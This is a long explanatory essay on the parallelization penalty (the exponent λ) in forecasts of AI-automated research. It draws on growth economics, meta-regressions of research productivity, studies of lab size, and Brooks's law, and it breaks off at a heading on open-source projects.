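# The parallelization penalty: how the number of AI researcher copies translates into research output

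## What the exponent measures

The parallelization penalty is the output that research loses when many researchers work at the same time. A team of thirty rarely gets thirty times as much done in a year as one person would. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and Charles Jones's work brought it into the standard models of economic growth. More recently, it has become an input to forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress may speed up a great deal. Anyone making such a forecast has to estimate how much faster a laboratory's research would go if it ran thirty times as many AI researchers.

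*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that meets two conditions. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty agents for each of its human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder.

Forecasters usually answer the question with a power law. Write N for the number of copies, meaning AI researchers that run at the same time. Then

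effective research effort = N^λ

The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no penalty, and at 0 extra copies add no research output, so a lower λ means a heavier penalty. With thirty times as many copies, the choice of λ makes a large difference to output.

| λ | Gain in effective effort from 30 times the copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
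| 0.3 | 2.8 |

A gain of 7.7 means that the larger workforce gets as much thinking done as the original one would if everyone in it worked 7.7 times as fast. The power law also implies that every doubling multiplies effort by the same factor. At λ = 0.6 that factor is about 1.5, whether the laboratory goes from 10 copies to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. This is a simplifying assumption, and some writers drop it. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about companies with fewer or more workers than today's, in effect uses 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With those values, the fivefold increase and the fiftyfold increase each multiply effort by roughly three.

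Forecasters ultimately care about progress, and effort is only an input to it, so Kokotajlo and Lifland define a progress multiplier, how many times faster AI software improves with AI researchers than it would without them. They imagine one leading project that uses AI to improve its algorithms and another that is not allowed to. Neither can add much computing power. If the project without AI needs five weeks to match one week of the other's progress, the multiplier is 5.

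### Where the loss comes from

Duplicated work is the most familiar source of the parallelization penalty. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, contrasts research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory owner who doubles every input can at least repeat the same process and sell twice as many goods. Two research teams can also do the same thing twice, but a second blueprint for the same floorplan is worth almost nothing. If two teams in one laboratory spend a week testing the same change to a training algorithm, the laboratory pays for two weeks of work but learns only what one team would have found.

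Rival organisations also duplicate each other's work, and secrecy makes this hard to avoid. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, a critique of Tom Davidson's early takeoff model, gives the examples of Apple and Microsoft each putting a full team on the same innovation, and of the United States and China running separate military AI programmes. Such duplication lowers estimates of λ for a whole industry, but there should be less of it within a single developer that runs all the copies itself.

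Coordination also takes time from research. Researchers who want to avoid duplicating each other must divide up the problem, read one another's results, move people off dead ends and fit the pieces together. A group of three has three working relationships to maintain, and a group of thirty has 435. Large groups don't maintain them all, which is why they have managers and meetings, and why some findings never reach the person who needed them.

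Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Training runs are serial too, since each computation depends on earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

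Amdahl's law, from computer architecture, quantifies this kind of waiting. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast, the whole goes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. Speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole project only about 1.65 times as fast, and an infinite speedup of that 40% would raise this to about 1.67. Amdahl's law therefore limits the total speedup, while N^λ keeps growing with N, so their predictions diverge as copies multiply.

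Running work in parallel is less efficient even when no step depends on another, because early results can show which later work is unnecessary. The economist F. M. Scherer considered a project with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. He showed that, under a variety of assumptions, a manager can shorten the project only at a cost that rises at an increasing rate. Suppose each approach takes a month to try and succeeds one time in ten. A single team trying them in turn needs ten months on average. Thirty teams trying thirty approaches at once need just over one month, so the search goes 9.6 times as fast but uses about thirty-one trials instead of ten. That is a λ of about 0.66 in the power law, even though no team repeated another's work or spent time on coordination.

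Weaker recruits explain part of the loss in human research. A fast-growing field has usually already hired its most able people, so the average newcomer contributes less. Output per researcher then falls, and anyone counting heads may attribute the drop to crowding. Measuring effort in money has a similar flaw, because a boom raises salaries and each dollar then buys less research.

### What changes when the researchers are copies

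Human recruits tend to become less able as more are hired, but every copy of a model is as able as the first. In this respect, a λ estimated from human researchers overstates the parallelization penalty for AI.

Coordination should get easier as well. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and identical context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. He expects a large one-time improvement from the switch to machine researchers. Sharing a log takes no effort, but each copy still has to spend time reading it, and somebody still has to decide which of a million copies does what. One commenter on the *Review Report* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that copies which share knowledge almost instantly are closer to one giant researcher than to a crowd of individuals.

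AI copies still have to wait for experiments, which take as long for them as for people, and ten thousand copies can duplicate one another's work as easily as ten thousand people can.

Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more easily than human researchers do because they share blind spots, a problem with no close human equivalent. If every copy ranks the same idea first, they will all choose the same experiment unless something makes them differ. When one copy misses an error, the copy checking its work will probably miss it too. Trammell imagines that every instance of Claude Fable 5, a current model, is as smart as Einstein, and suggests that Einstein working with Niels Bohr might still have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could. He considers this a severe limitation today but expects it to ease, because developers can fine-tune copies to think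 differently far more easily than anyone can alter a human mind.

λ could be higher for AI copies than for human researchers because the recruits are better and coordination is easier, or lower because the copies share blind spots. This reasoning alone doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### More copies or faster copies

A laboratory can add research labour by running more copies or by running each copy faster. The parallelization penalty does not apply to the speed of each copy, called serial speed. A copy that thinks thirty times as fast does not duplicate a colleague's work or have anyone new to brief, and it finishes each step sooner, so the next can begin. If an argument has thirty steps, each of which takes a day at normal speed and builds on the last, one copy running thirty times as fast finishes it in a day. Thirty copies at normal speed still need thirty days, because they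 cannot work on the steps in parallel.

Forecasters who treat speed and the number of copies separately multiply effort by the full increase in speed, but by only N^λ for an N-fold increase in copies. With thirty times the copies, thirty times the speed and λ = 0.6, raw labour rises 900-fold and effective effort about 230-fold. A developer with a fixed stock of chips may be able to run fewer copies at higher speed, and it gains more from doing so when the penalty is heavier.

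Speed does have a limit of its own, since a fast thinker still waits for experiments. That loss belongs to a different parameter.

### Thinking against experiments

Better AI software comes from ideas and from tests of those ideas. The tests use experiment compute, the computing power used to run experiments rather than the researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a world in which thirty copies, each thinking thirty times as fast, replace every employee. The researchers expected experiment compute to limit progress despite the 900-fold rise in labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason similarly about coding. They suppose that superhuman coders write experiment code about a hundred times faster, but expect a much smaller gain in overall research speed because the company still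 has to run the experiments and decide what to try next.

The labour weight α (alpha) expresses this. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines cognitive labour L and experiment compute C into one research input:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Forethought sets α at 0.5, which gives thinking and experiments equal weight in software progress. If experiment compute stays fixed, running thirty times as many copies then multiplies the rate of software progress by 30^(λα). The product λα is called the combined exponent, p. With λ = 0.6, p is 0.3, so thirty times the copies makes progress 2.8 times as fast. When the copies instead run thirty times as fast, α applies but λ does not, and progress is 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Both changes together make it about 15 times as fast.

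The 2.8 also appears in the last row of the table above, where it comes from λ = 0.3 with no allowance for experiments. A forecaster who quotes "an exponent of 0.3" may mean either a heavy parallelization penalty or a moderate one combined with a shortage of experiment compute. Better coordination among copies helps in both cases, and in the second, more chips for experiments would also help.

Forethought's formula assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments at a steady rate no matter how lopsided the mix becomes, an assumption Forethought flags as important. If a laboratory needs the two in closer to fixed proportions, extra copies stop helping sooner than p = 0.3 implies.

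Forethought also applies λ in two different ways. Its main equation raises the whole research input, including experiments, to the power λ, whereas its worked example raises only the number of copies to λ. Both versions give the same p for extra copies, but they give different results for extra experiment compute. With the values above, doubling experiment compute speeds progress by a factor of 1.23 in the main equation and 1.41 in the worked example. The main equation also applies the same penalty to speed as to copies, while the worked example applies no penalty to speed.

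### Ideas that get harder to find

The parameter that readers most often confuse with λ is β (beta), the fishing-out parameter. It describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find as technology advances. λ compares a large workforce with a small one at the same moment, while β compares the same workforce at an early date and a late one. In Forethought's main equation, with S for the level of AI software and a for a constant,

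growth rate of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

If research input stays the same, every doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β. At Forethought's median β of 0.25, the growth rate falls by about 16% with each doubling.

Once AI systems do the research, better software supplies more researchers. Each doubling of S doubles the cognitive labour, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα), but it also divides the pace by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λα is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters summarise this balance with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It equals λ/β when all research inputs grow, and λα/β when only labour does. Forethought's medians give 0.3/0.25, or 1.2, just above the threshold of 1. With those numbers, software would have to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement, before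 the pace doubled, and Forethought expects r to fall along the way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, all based on poor data.

Even a perfect estimate of r would not determine λ, because r is a ratio. With α at 0.5, an r of 1.2 is consistent with both λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, and λ = 0.3 and β = 0.125. Thirty times as many copies would make progress 2.8 times as fast in the first case and 1.7 times as fast in the second. Historical records tend to mix the effects of λ and β, since research fields usually grow larger as they age. Trammell suggests separating them by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, so that only the number of agents varies.

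### When "penalty" means the exponent

The word "penalty" can also mislead. The online tool for Davidson's 2023 takeoff model has a setting labelled "R&D parallelization penalty", with a default of 0.7. This setting is λ, so raising it makes the loss smaller. The *Review Report*, which considers the tool too optimistic, asks for a "significantly larger penalty", by which it means a smaller number. Lowering the setting from 0.7 to 0.1, with everything else at the tool's best guess, moves the tool's most likely date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

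Another commenter on the *Review Report* noticed that the label also describes the wrong thing. According to the tool's documentation, the exponent applies to the output of the whole research process, not only to the number of people in it. If an AI assistant doubled every researcher's speed without adding any researchers, no more people would be working in parallel, but the tool would still reduce the gain from a factor of 2 to about 1.6 at its default setting.

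## Estimates from national and industry research statistics

Forecasters of AI takeoff borrowed λ from growth economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to correct models that did not fit the facts. Paul Romer and other economists had published those models around 1990. In Romer's version, researchers produce ideas that everyone can use, and each researcher's output is proportional to the stock of existing ideas. Doubling the number of researchers therefore permanently doubles the growth rate of technology, a prediction economists call a scale effect.

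Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the prediction conflicts with the record of industrialised countries. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet productivity growth had not risen. Jones kept most of Romer's model but gave the number of researchers and the stock of ideas an exponent each:

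rate of new ideas = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ is the parallelization exponent.
- β is the fishing-out parameter.

Economists usually write φ (phi) for the exponent 1−β, which combines two opposing effects: old ideas help researchers find new ones, but they also use up the easy discoveries. Romer's model assumes λ = 1 and β = 0, so the first effect outweighs the second. At β = 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 a larger stock of ideas makes the next one harder to find. Forethought's equation for software growth is the same law divided by the level of technology, with a mix of thinking and experiments in place of L.

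That division shows what Jones changed:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

When β is above zero, each advance in technology makes further growth harder, and only a growing research workforce can keep the growth rate up. Doubling the workforce once raises the growth rate temporarily and the level of technology permanently. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and that number cannot outgrow the population indefinitely.

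### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

Growth statistics come mostly from long stretches in which research and technology both grew at fairly steady rates, and such data cannot pin down λ. If technology grows at a constant rate, then L^λ ÷ A^β must stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. L^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Hence

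λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of researchers

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, the ratio of technology growth to researcher growth is 0.5. This fits λ = 1 with β = 2, where researchers never get in each other's way but ideas become scarce quickly. It fits λ = 0.5 with β = 1 equally well, where crowding wastes much of the extra effort but ideas become scarce half as fast. An economist could not tell which pair of values is correct even from a century of perfect data on steady growth.

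The two scenarios start to differ when the number of researchers jumps, for example if it doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4% a year as before.

| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology just after the jump | 4% a year | 2.8% a year |
| Lead over the old path after 10 years | 15% | 7.5% |
| Lead over the old path in the long run | 41% | 41% |

The long-run lead is the same in both cases because it depends only on λ/β. The lead in the first decade depends on λ itself, so takeoff forecasters need to know λ. Multiplying a laboratory's researchers by thirty immediately makes research thirty times as fast if λ is 1, but 5.5 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

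Jones and Williams (1999) met the same problem with American data in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, which asks whether the economy spends too much or too little on research. Crowding is a reason to spend less. They used growth rates of 3.47% a year for industry's research spending and 1.25% for productivity to calculate the φ that each of four values of λ would require, and all four pairs fit the same growth record.

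| λ | β, counting designs | β, measuring productivity | Gain in effort from 30 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 1.00 | 0.54 | 2.8 | 30 |

The two columns for β differ because one measures technology in designs for new products and the other in productivity, and a 1% increase in designs raises productivity by only about 0.2%. Progress therefore looks about five times as fast in designs, and the ratio λ/β is 1.84 measured in designs but 0.36 measured in productivity. Comparisons of returns to research across fields need to use the same measure of technology. λ is the same under either measure because it describes how research effort changes with the number of researchers.

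An economy can also grow steadily without having reached its long-run path. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, concluded from rising education and research intensity that the United States was far from its own. The formula for the ratio still holds, because it requires only constant growth rates, but the denominator must be the growth rate of research itself. Using the growth rate of the labour force in Jones and Williams's data, 1.44% a year, instead of the 3.47% for research would give a ratio of 0.87 for productivity, more than twice the correct one.

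### What kind of data could separate the two

A sudden change in the number of researchers would let economists estimate λ separately from β, because β has little effect until the stock of ideas has changed much, which takes years. Wars, crash programmes and abrupt cuts to research budgets are the closest examples. But statisticians rarely have a good measure of technology over such short periods, and research results often arrive years after the spending.

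The main alternative is to compare places or industries. Two industries that draw on the same stock of ideas but employ different numbers of researchers have the same A and different L. But researchers are not distributed across industries at random. Firms hire where discoveries look likely, so a large field may be productive because it was promising to begin with, which makes estimates of λ too high. Governments also send researchers to stubborn problems, which makes estimates too low. Economists try to correct for both biases with instrumental variables, which are outside influences, such as a change in tax rules, that affect how much research people do but not how promising it is.

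Researchers can also estimate both exponents in one equation by relating new ideas to research effort and the existing stock of ideas over time. Because effort and the stock of ideas mostly rise together, the estimates depend entirely on small departures from their trends, and a different choice of data or period can change the results a great deal.

### Crowding or scarcer ideas

The best-known study of research statistics, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nick Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, breaks growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each, but does not settle the value of λ. Its most quoted case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Jones writes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* that keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early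 1970s.

Calculating research output as the number of researchers times their productivity assumes λ = 1, which attributes the entire 18-fold decline in productivity per researcher to ideas becoming harder to find. With λ = 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers would raise effective effort only 4.2-fold, so ideas would be about four times as hard to find and crowding would account for the rest of the decline. With λ = 0.2, effective effort would have less than doubled.

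The chip record still gives the ratio λ/β. Density doubled about 21 times over four decades while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so the ratio is about 5. β is then about 0.2 if λ is 1, and about 0.1 if λ is 0.5. Both pairs of values reproduce the history of Moore's law, but their predictions of what thirty times as many chip researchers would achieve in their first year differ by a factor of 5.5.

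### What an extra dollar of research returns

Jones and Williams found a way to estimate λ without relying on the growth trend alone. Economists had long compared industries to see whether those that spend a larger share of their output on research have faster total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. These economists interpreted the result as a rate of return. If productivity grows 0.3 points faster in an industry that spends one more percentage point of its output on research, the return is 30%.

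Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, worked out what such a comparison measures when researchers crowd each other:

estimated return = λ × productivity growth ÷ research share of output

Under a power law, λ is the return on an extra dollar of research divided by the return on the average dollar. American industry spent about 2.2% of private output on research, and productivity grew by 1.25% a year. If research produced all of that growth, the average dollar returned 57 cents a year. The studies suggest that an extra dollar returns about 30 cents, which would make λ about 0.53.

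In their 1999 paper, Jones and Williams rounded this to 0.5 and called it a lower bound because they considered both 30% and 2.2% to be on the low side. They were not confident enough to adopt a single value, so they ran their model for every λ between 0 and 1. Their caution was justified, because plausible changes to the inputs change the estimate substantially.

| Estimated return | Research share of output | Implied λ |
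|---|---|---|
| 17%, the lowest of the industry studies they list | 2.2% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 2.2% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 3.1%, with government research included | 0.74 |
| 71%, the lowest that adds gains to customer industries | 2.2% | 1.25 |

The 17% estimate shows that 0.5 is not a strict floor. It is also the least complete measure of the gains from research, because it leaves out those in other industries. A new computer may raise productivity more at the banks that buy it than at the company that makes it. Three of the listed studies add an estimate of the gains in other industries and find total returns of 71% to 107%. Such returns imply a λ above 1, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive on balance. Jones and Williams's model rules this out by assumption. The estimates of gains in other industries are imprecise, with standard errors of 20 to 39 percentage points,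 so they are weak evidence against crowding.

Smaller corrections also tend to raise the figure. The statistics often count research staff twice, once as research and once as ordinary labour, which makes the measured return too low. Mark Schankerman put the error at about 10 percentage points, and Bronwyn Hall and Jacques Mairesse put it at 3 to 4. If the return is 30%, adding 10 points raises λ to about 0.7, and adding 3 to 4 points raises it to about 0.6.

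The assumption that research produces all productivity growth matters more. Jones himself has attributed part of the strong growth of the past half-century to better education and less misallocation of resources. If research accounts for only three-quarters of productivity growth, the average dollar spent on it returns about 43 cents instead of 57, and the same 30% return implies a λ of 0.70. If research accounts for half, λ is slightly above 1.

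An opposing worry is that an industry that has done a great deal of research for decades may have already used up its easier discoveries, and would then grow more slowly than its spending suggests. A simple comparison between industries would underestimate the return to research, and so λ, because it ignores this fishing out. Jones and Williams showed that other omitted influences could bias the estimate upward, and they assumed that the errors were small because most studies control for conditions in each industry.

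The returns data favour a λ of 0.5 or more for research across an economy, but only if the estimated returns reflect what research caused. Jones and Williams acknowledged that reverse causation and poor measurement could bias these estimates.

### The meta-regression

A larger body of work suggests a much lower λ. Studies of the "knowledge production function" relate a count of new ideas, often patents, to the resources spent on research and the stock of earlier knowledge. The exponent on resources is an estimate of λ. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) is a meta-regression of such estimates, meaning a regression in which each data point is a published estimate and the explanatory variables are features of the study that produced it.

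They found an average of about 0.2. At that value, thirty times as many researchers produce only twice as much effective effort. They also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to favour certain results, so the published estimates are not a neutral sample. The spread between studies was wide enough that Sequeira and Neves gave it as their reason for doing the analysis, and several features of the studies explained part of it:

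- Estimates were higher when a study counted research workers.
- They were higher when the study allowed for links with other countries.
- They were higher when the authors used instrumental variables.
- They were lower when the sample contained only rich countries, and when the size of the population stood in for research effort.

The pattern suggests that 0.2 is too low. Population is a crude measure of research effort, and errors in an explanatory variable generally pull its estimated effect towards zero. Instrumental variables can correct for such errors, and studies that use them report higher exponents, as this explanation predicts. If the main problem were that promising fields attract more researchers, a good instrument should lower the estimate instead.

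The lower figure for rich countries is harder to interpret. Rich countries do most of the world's original research and may duplicate one another's work more, in which case their λ is the relevant one for a frontier laboratory. Or they may be so similar that the data contain little variation from which to estimate λ.

The average of 0.2 is also hard to reconcile with estimates of the returns to research. If λ were 0.2 and the average research dollar returned 57 cents, an extra dollar would return about 11 cents. Every industry study that Jones and Williams list found a higher return. The predicted return would be even lower if research produced only part of productivity growth.

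Patents may explain some of the conflict. In 1992 Samuel Kortum, also using patent data, estimated a parameter like λ at about 0.2. Jones and Williams doubted the result, partly because Kortum's framework differed from theirs and partly because the total number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. Research effort rose greatly over that period, so treating patents as a count of ideas would imply that the additional researchers found almost nothing, even though productivity kept growing. The number of patents is therefore probably a poor guide to how much research achieves.

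The low average would also have awkward consequences for policy. In Jones and Williams's 1999 model, a λ of 0.25 makes the best level of research spending 6.5% of output, just under the 6.6% that the market would choose. Sequeira and Neves conclude that governments, most of which subsidise research, should tax it instead. An average of 0.2 is therefore far from the usual view that society does too little research, although this doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

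A companion study, Neves and Sequeira's (2018) *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, applied the same method to the other exponent, φ, and found it high but below 1. This implies that β is small but positive, as Jones supposed, so a one-off increase in researchers raises the level of technology but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

### Salaries and recruits

Rising salaries and weaker recruits make estimates of λ lower than the value for AI copies, even if economists measure everything else well. Tom Davidson raised both points in a comment replying to Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He granted that Kannegieter might be right to ask for a heavier penalty, but argued that these two effects account for part of the apparent penalty.

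Changes in salaries distort any estimate of λ based on spending. Suppose that spending on a field quadruples while salaries rise by 50%. The field then has about 2.7 times as many researchers, and if the true λ is 0.7, it does about twice as much effective research. An analyst who uses spending instead of the number of researchers will calculate a λ of 0.5.

Economists can correct for rising salaries by dividing research spending by the going wage or by counting researchers directly. In the meta-regression, studies that count workers give higher estimates, as one would expect if rising salaries had lowered the others. The 0.53 from Jones and Williams is based on spending and needs a similar correction, which would raise it to 0.75 with the invented figures above. The corrected figure is the relevant one for AI copies because a laboratory that assigns more of its existing chips to running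 them does not have to offer the later copies higher pay.

The quality of recruits is harder to adjust for. If a field doubles in size and the newcomers are 60% as productive as the people already there, its capacity rises by a factor of 1.6. An estimate based on headcount would then give an exponent of 0.68, even if nobody duplicated work or lost time to meetings. If the true λ were 0.7, the estimate would be 0.47. With both distortions at these sizes, an estimate based on spending would be about 0.34.

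The sizes in these examples are illustrative, since neither Davidson nor Kannegieter measured them. Quality can also rise over long periods. Jones's work on American growth stresses rising educational attainment, and a researcher in 1995 had better computers than one in 1955. If researchers improve as their number grows, a headcount understates the increase in effort and the estimate of λ is too high. Davidson's argument is strongest for a sudden boom in a single field, where pay adjusts faster than the supply of trained people. It is weaker for a national economy over forty years, because universities have time to train more scientists.

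### From an economy to one laboratory

Even an accurate λ for the American economy would measure something different from the λ of a single AI developer. Much of the loss in growth models comes from rival firms duplicating each other's work, sometimes deliberately in a race for a patent. In the model of Jones and Williams, each firm is so small that doubling its research doubles its discoveries, and the penalty appears only when all firms expand together.

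Taken literally, this assumption would give one laboratory a λ of 1. But Jones and Williams made it to keep the mathematics manageable, and it cannot hold for a developer whose copies do a large share of all research in their field, because those copies would crowd each other. Removing rivalry raises λ above the economy-wide value by an unknown amount.

The breadth of an economy, however, is a reason to expect a larger penalty in an AI laboratory than in national statistics. When a country doubles its research workforce, some of the new people go into fields that barely existed before, such as biotechnology in the 1970s, where they do not crowd the chemists and engineers already at work. A laboratory that runs thirty times as many copies to improve one family of models can spread them over data, architecture, training methods and evaluation, but that range is narrower than a national economy's,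 and the best projects in each area will fill up sooner.

The inputs also differ, because Jones and Williams define research effort as the economic output devoted to research, which pays for both scientists and equipment. Doubling it means twice as many researchers with twice as many laboratories. Running thirty times as many copies on a fixed stock of experiment compute is closer to hiring thirty times as many scientists without adding laboratories. A λ estimated from spending data can describe a developer that expands copies and compute together. If the developer adds only copies, the forecaster must also account for the shortage of experiments through the labour weight α.

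At 3.47% a year, American industry would need about a century to increase its research spending thirtyfold, whereas an AI laboratory might make the same increase within months of finishing a capable model. Over a century, firms reorganise, universities open departments and new journals appear, all of which reduces crowding. Copies may need less time to organise than people do, but the growth statistics include no similarly fast increase from which to estimate how much less.

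Jones and Williams's figures for research growth cover a still narrower range. From 1957 to 1997, spending rose 3.47% a year, or about fourfold in total, which is two doublings. Thirty times as many copies is almost five doublings, and going from a thousand human researchers to a million copies is ten. A forecaster who applies an economy-wide λ to either case is assuming that the power law holds far beyond the increases used to estimate λ.

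## Studies of laboratory size and software teams

National statistics mix crowding within research groups with duplication between them. Comparisons of individual laboratories or software projects of different sizes can measure crowding within a group separately. Researchers usually fit output = a × size^b. The exponent b is the closest equivalent of λ for a single team, but it describes how papers or lines of code increase with team size, and these are only proxies for research progress.

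### Papers from larger laboratories

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 academics in British biology departments and used replies from 398 principal investigators, who head research groups. Each reported how many people were in the group that day, and Cook and colleagues counted the papers each investigator had published over the previous five years. Groups had between 1 and 31 members and averaged 7.3. The number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57, so a group three times as large published about 1.9 times as many. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in output.

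The raw counts fit a straight line of about 10 papers plus 1.9 for every member besides the principal investigator, and curves that allowed for diminishing returns fit no better. This is evidence against reading the exponent of 0.57 as a moderate parallelization penalty. On the fitted line, a group of 2 publishes 12 papers and a group of 20 publishes 46. Ten times the people produce 3.9 times the papers, an exponent of 0.59, even though the last recruit adds as much as the first. The exponent is below 1 because the principal investigator accounts for about as many papers as five other members, and each recruit spreads that contribution over more people. Cook and colleagues therefore doubt that large groups are inefficient. They also calculated that papers would rise in proportion to cost if other members cost a fifth as much as a principal investigator.

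The fitted slope of 0.57 is probably biased in both directions. A headcount taken on one day is a rough guide to five years of staffing, and errors of this kind flatten the slope. But successful scientists attract students and grants, so large groups look more productive than their size alone would make them. The sample contains no group larger than 31.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, related output to funding instead of the number of people. They followed 374 university researchers who received grants from Canada's science and engineering council in 2002, and compared four years of funding with four measures of scientific impact. The exponents on grant size were as follows.

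| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Grant size explained between 3% and 28% of the variation. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose grants grew in the following four years did not, on average, go on to publish more. Comparing researchers with their own earlier records removes differences in talent, so this result suggests that some of the slope in the table arises because better scientists win larger grants.

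These exponents are a poor substitute for λ. The grants pay for students, supplies and fieldwork, but the same researcher still plans the work, so a larger grant leaves that person less attention for each part of it. Fortin and Currie also could not observe all of their subjects' other funding.

Other researchers have reached different answers from Cook and colleagues' 0.57. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a review of 51 studies, reports increasing returns to scale in 15 studies and diminishing returns in 9, but 9 of the 15 concern whole universities or institutes. Among the 12 studies of research teams, three found increasing returns, three found constant returns and three found diminishing returns. Two others found that productivity rises with size and then falls, and one was unclear.

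### Why papers, citations and novelty disagree

In the Canadian data, the exponent for total citations is about 0.3 to 0.4 higher than the exponent for papers. Total citations are the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper, so their exponent is higher if better-funded researchers also write more heavily cited papers. Cook and colleagues found a weak version of this pattern, with citations per paper rising as group size to the power 0.12. Adding that to the exponent of 0.57 for papers gives roughly 0.69 for total citations. The higher figure is the better measure if a heavily cited paper represents more progress than an ignored one.

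Citations have their own bias, however. Fortin and Currie mention that researchers tend to cite famous authors over obscure ones who may deserve more credit. Large groups also have more former members and collaborators who know their work.

Counting only the most successful papers changes the answer again. Fortin and Currie compared one researcher who had a given grant with two researchers who each had half as much. The single researcher's best paper received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the pair's best paper, and the pair produced 20% more papers that were highly cited. Success varies so much between scientists that a second independent attempt is worth more than extra money for the first. This favors many small teams if their attempts are independent, but the attempts of identical copies may not be.

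Novelty is harder to measure than popularity. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises the best-known attempt, in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined citation patterns in 65 million papers, patents and software products. Teams of three or fewer more often introduced ideas that disrupted a field, while large teams more often developed recent, prominent ideas. Their disruption index is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources, which suggests that the work has replaced them. If later papers cite both, the work looks more like an extension of those sources.

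Other researchers dispute this finding. They argue that the index depends mechanically on how many references a paper lists, and they find with a different measure that large teams are more disruptive than small ones. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) responds that this measure mislabels developmental work as disruptive. It also finds that larger teams remain more likely to produce strongly developmental work after controlling for the number of references. Wu is defending his own earlier result, so a check by someone outside the dispute would help.

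Neither index gives a value for λ, because both describe the kind of work a team does, not how much. Large teams would be at less of a disadvantage if AI progress came mainly from refining known methods than if it came from new approaches. A developer could also divide ten thousand copies into thousands of small teams, and the exponent for a single growing team would then be of little use for predicting how total output changes.

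### Brooks's law

Software teams also face a parallelization penalty. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the code, usually from colleagues who would otherwise be writing it. Each extra person also adds lines of communication. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

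The amount of work lost depends on how much time each pair needs as well as on the number of pairs. Suppose everyone spends 1% of their time, about 24 minutes a week, keeping up with each colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, thirty do the work of 21, and fifty do the work of 25.5. Beyond about fifty, each newcomer lowers the total, whereas N^λ never falls as N grows. Real teams avoid this decline by splitting into groups that seldom need to talk to each other. Brooks recommended "surgical teams", in which a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and everyone else supports them.

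Brooks's law describes the short run, when a team has taken on newcomers who have not yet started to contribute. A λ estimated from teams that have had years to settle would not reflect that early loss of output.

### The dispute over open-source projects

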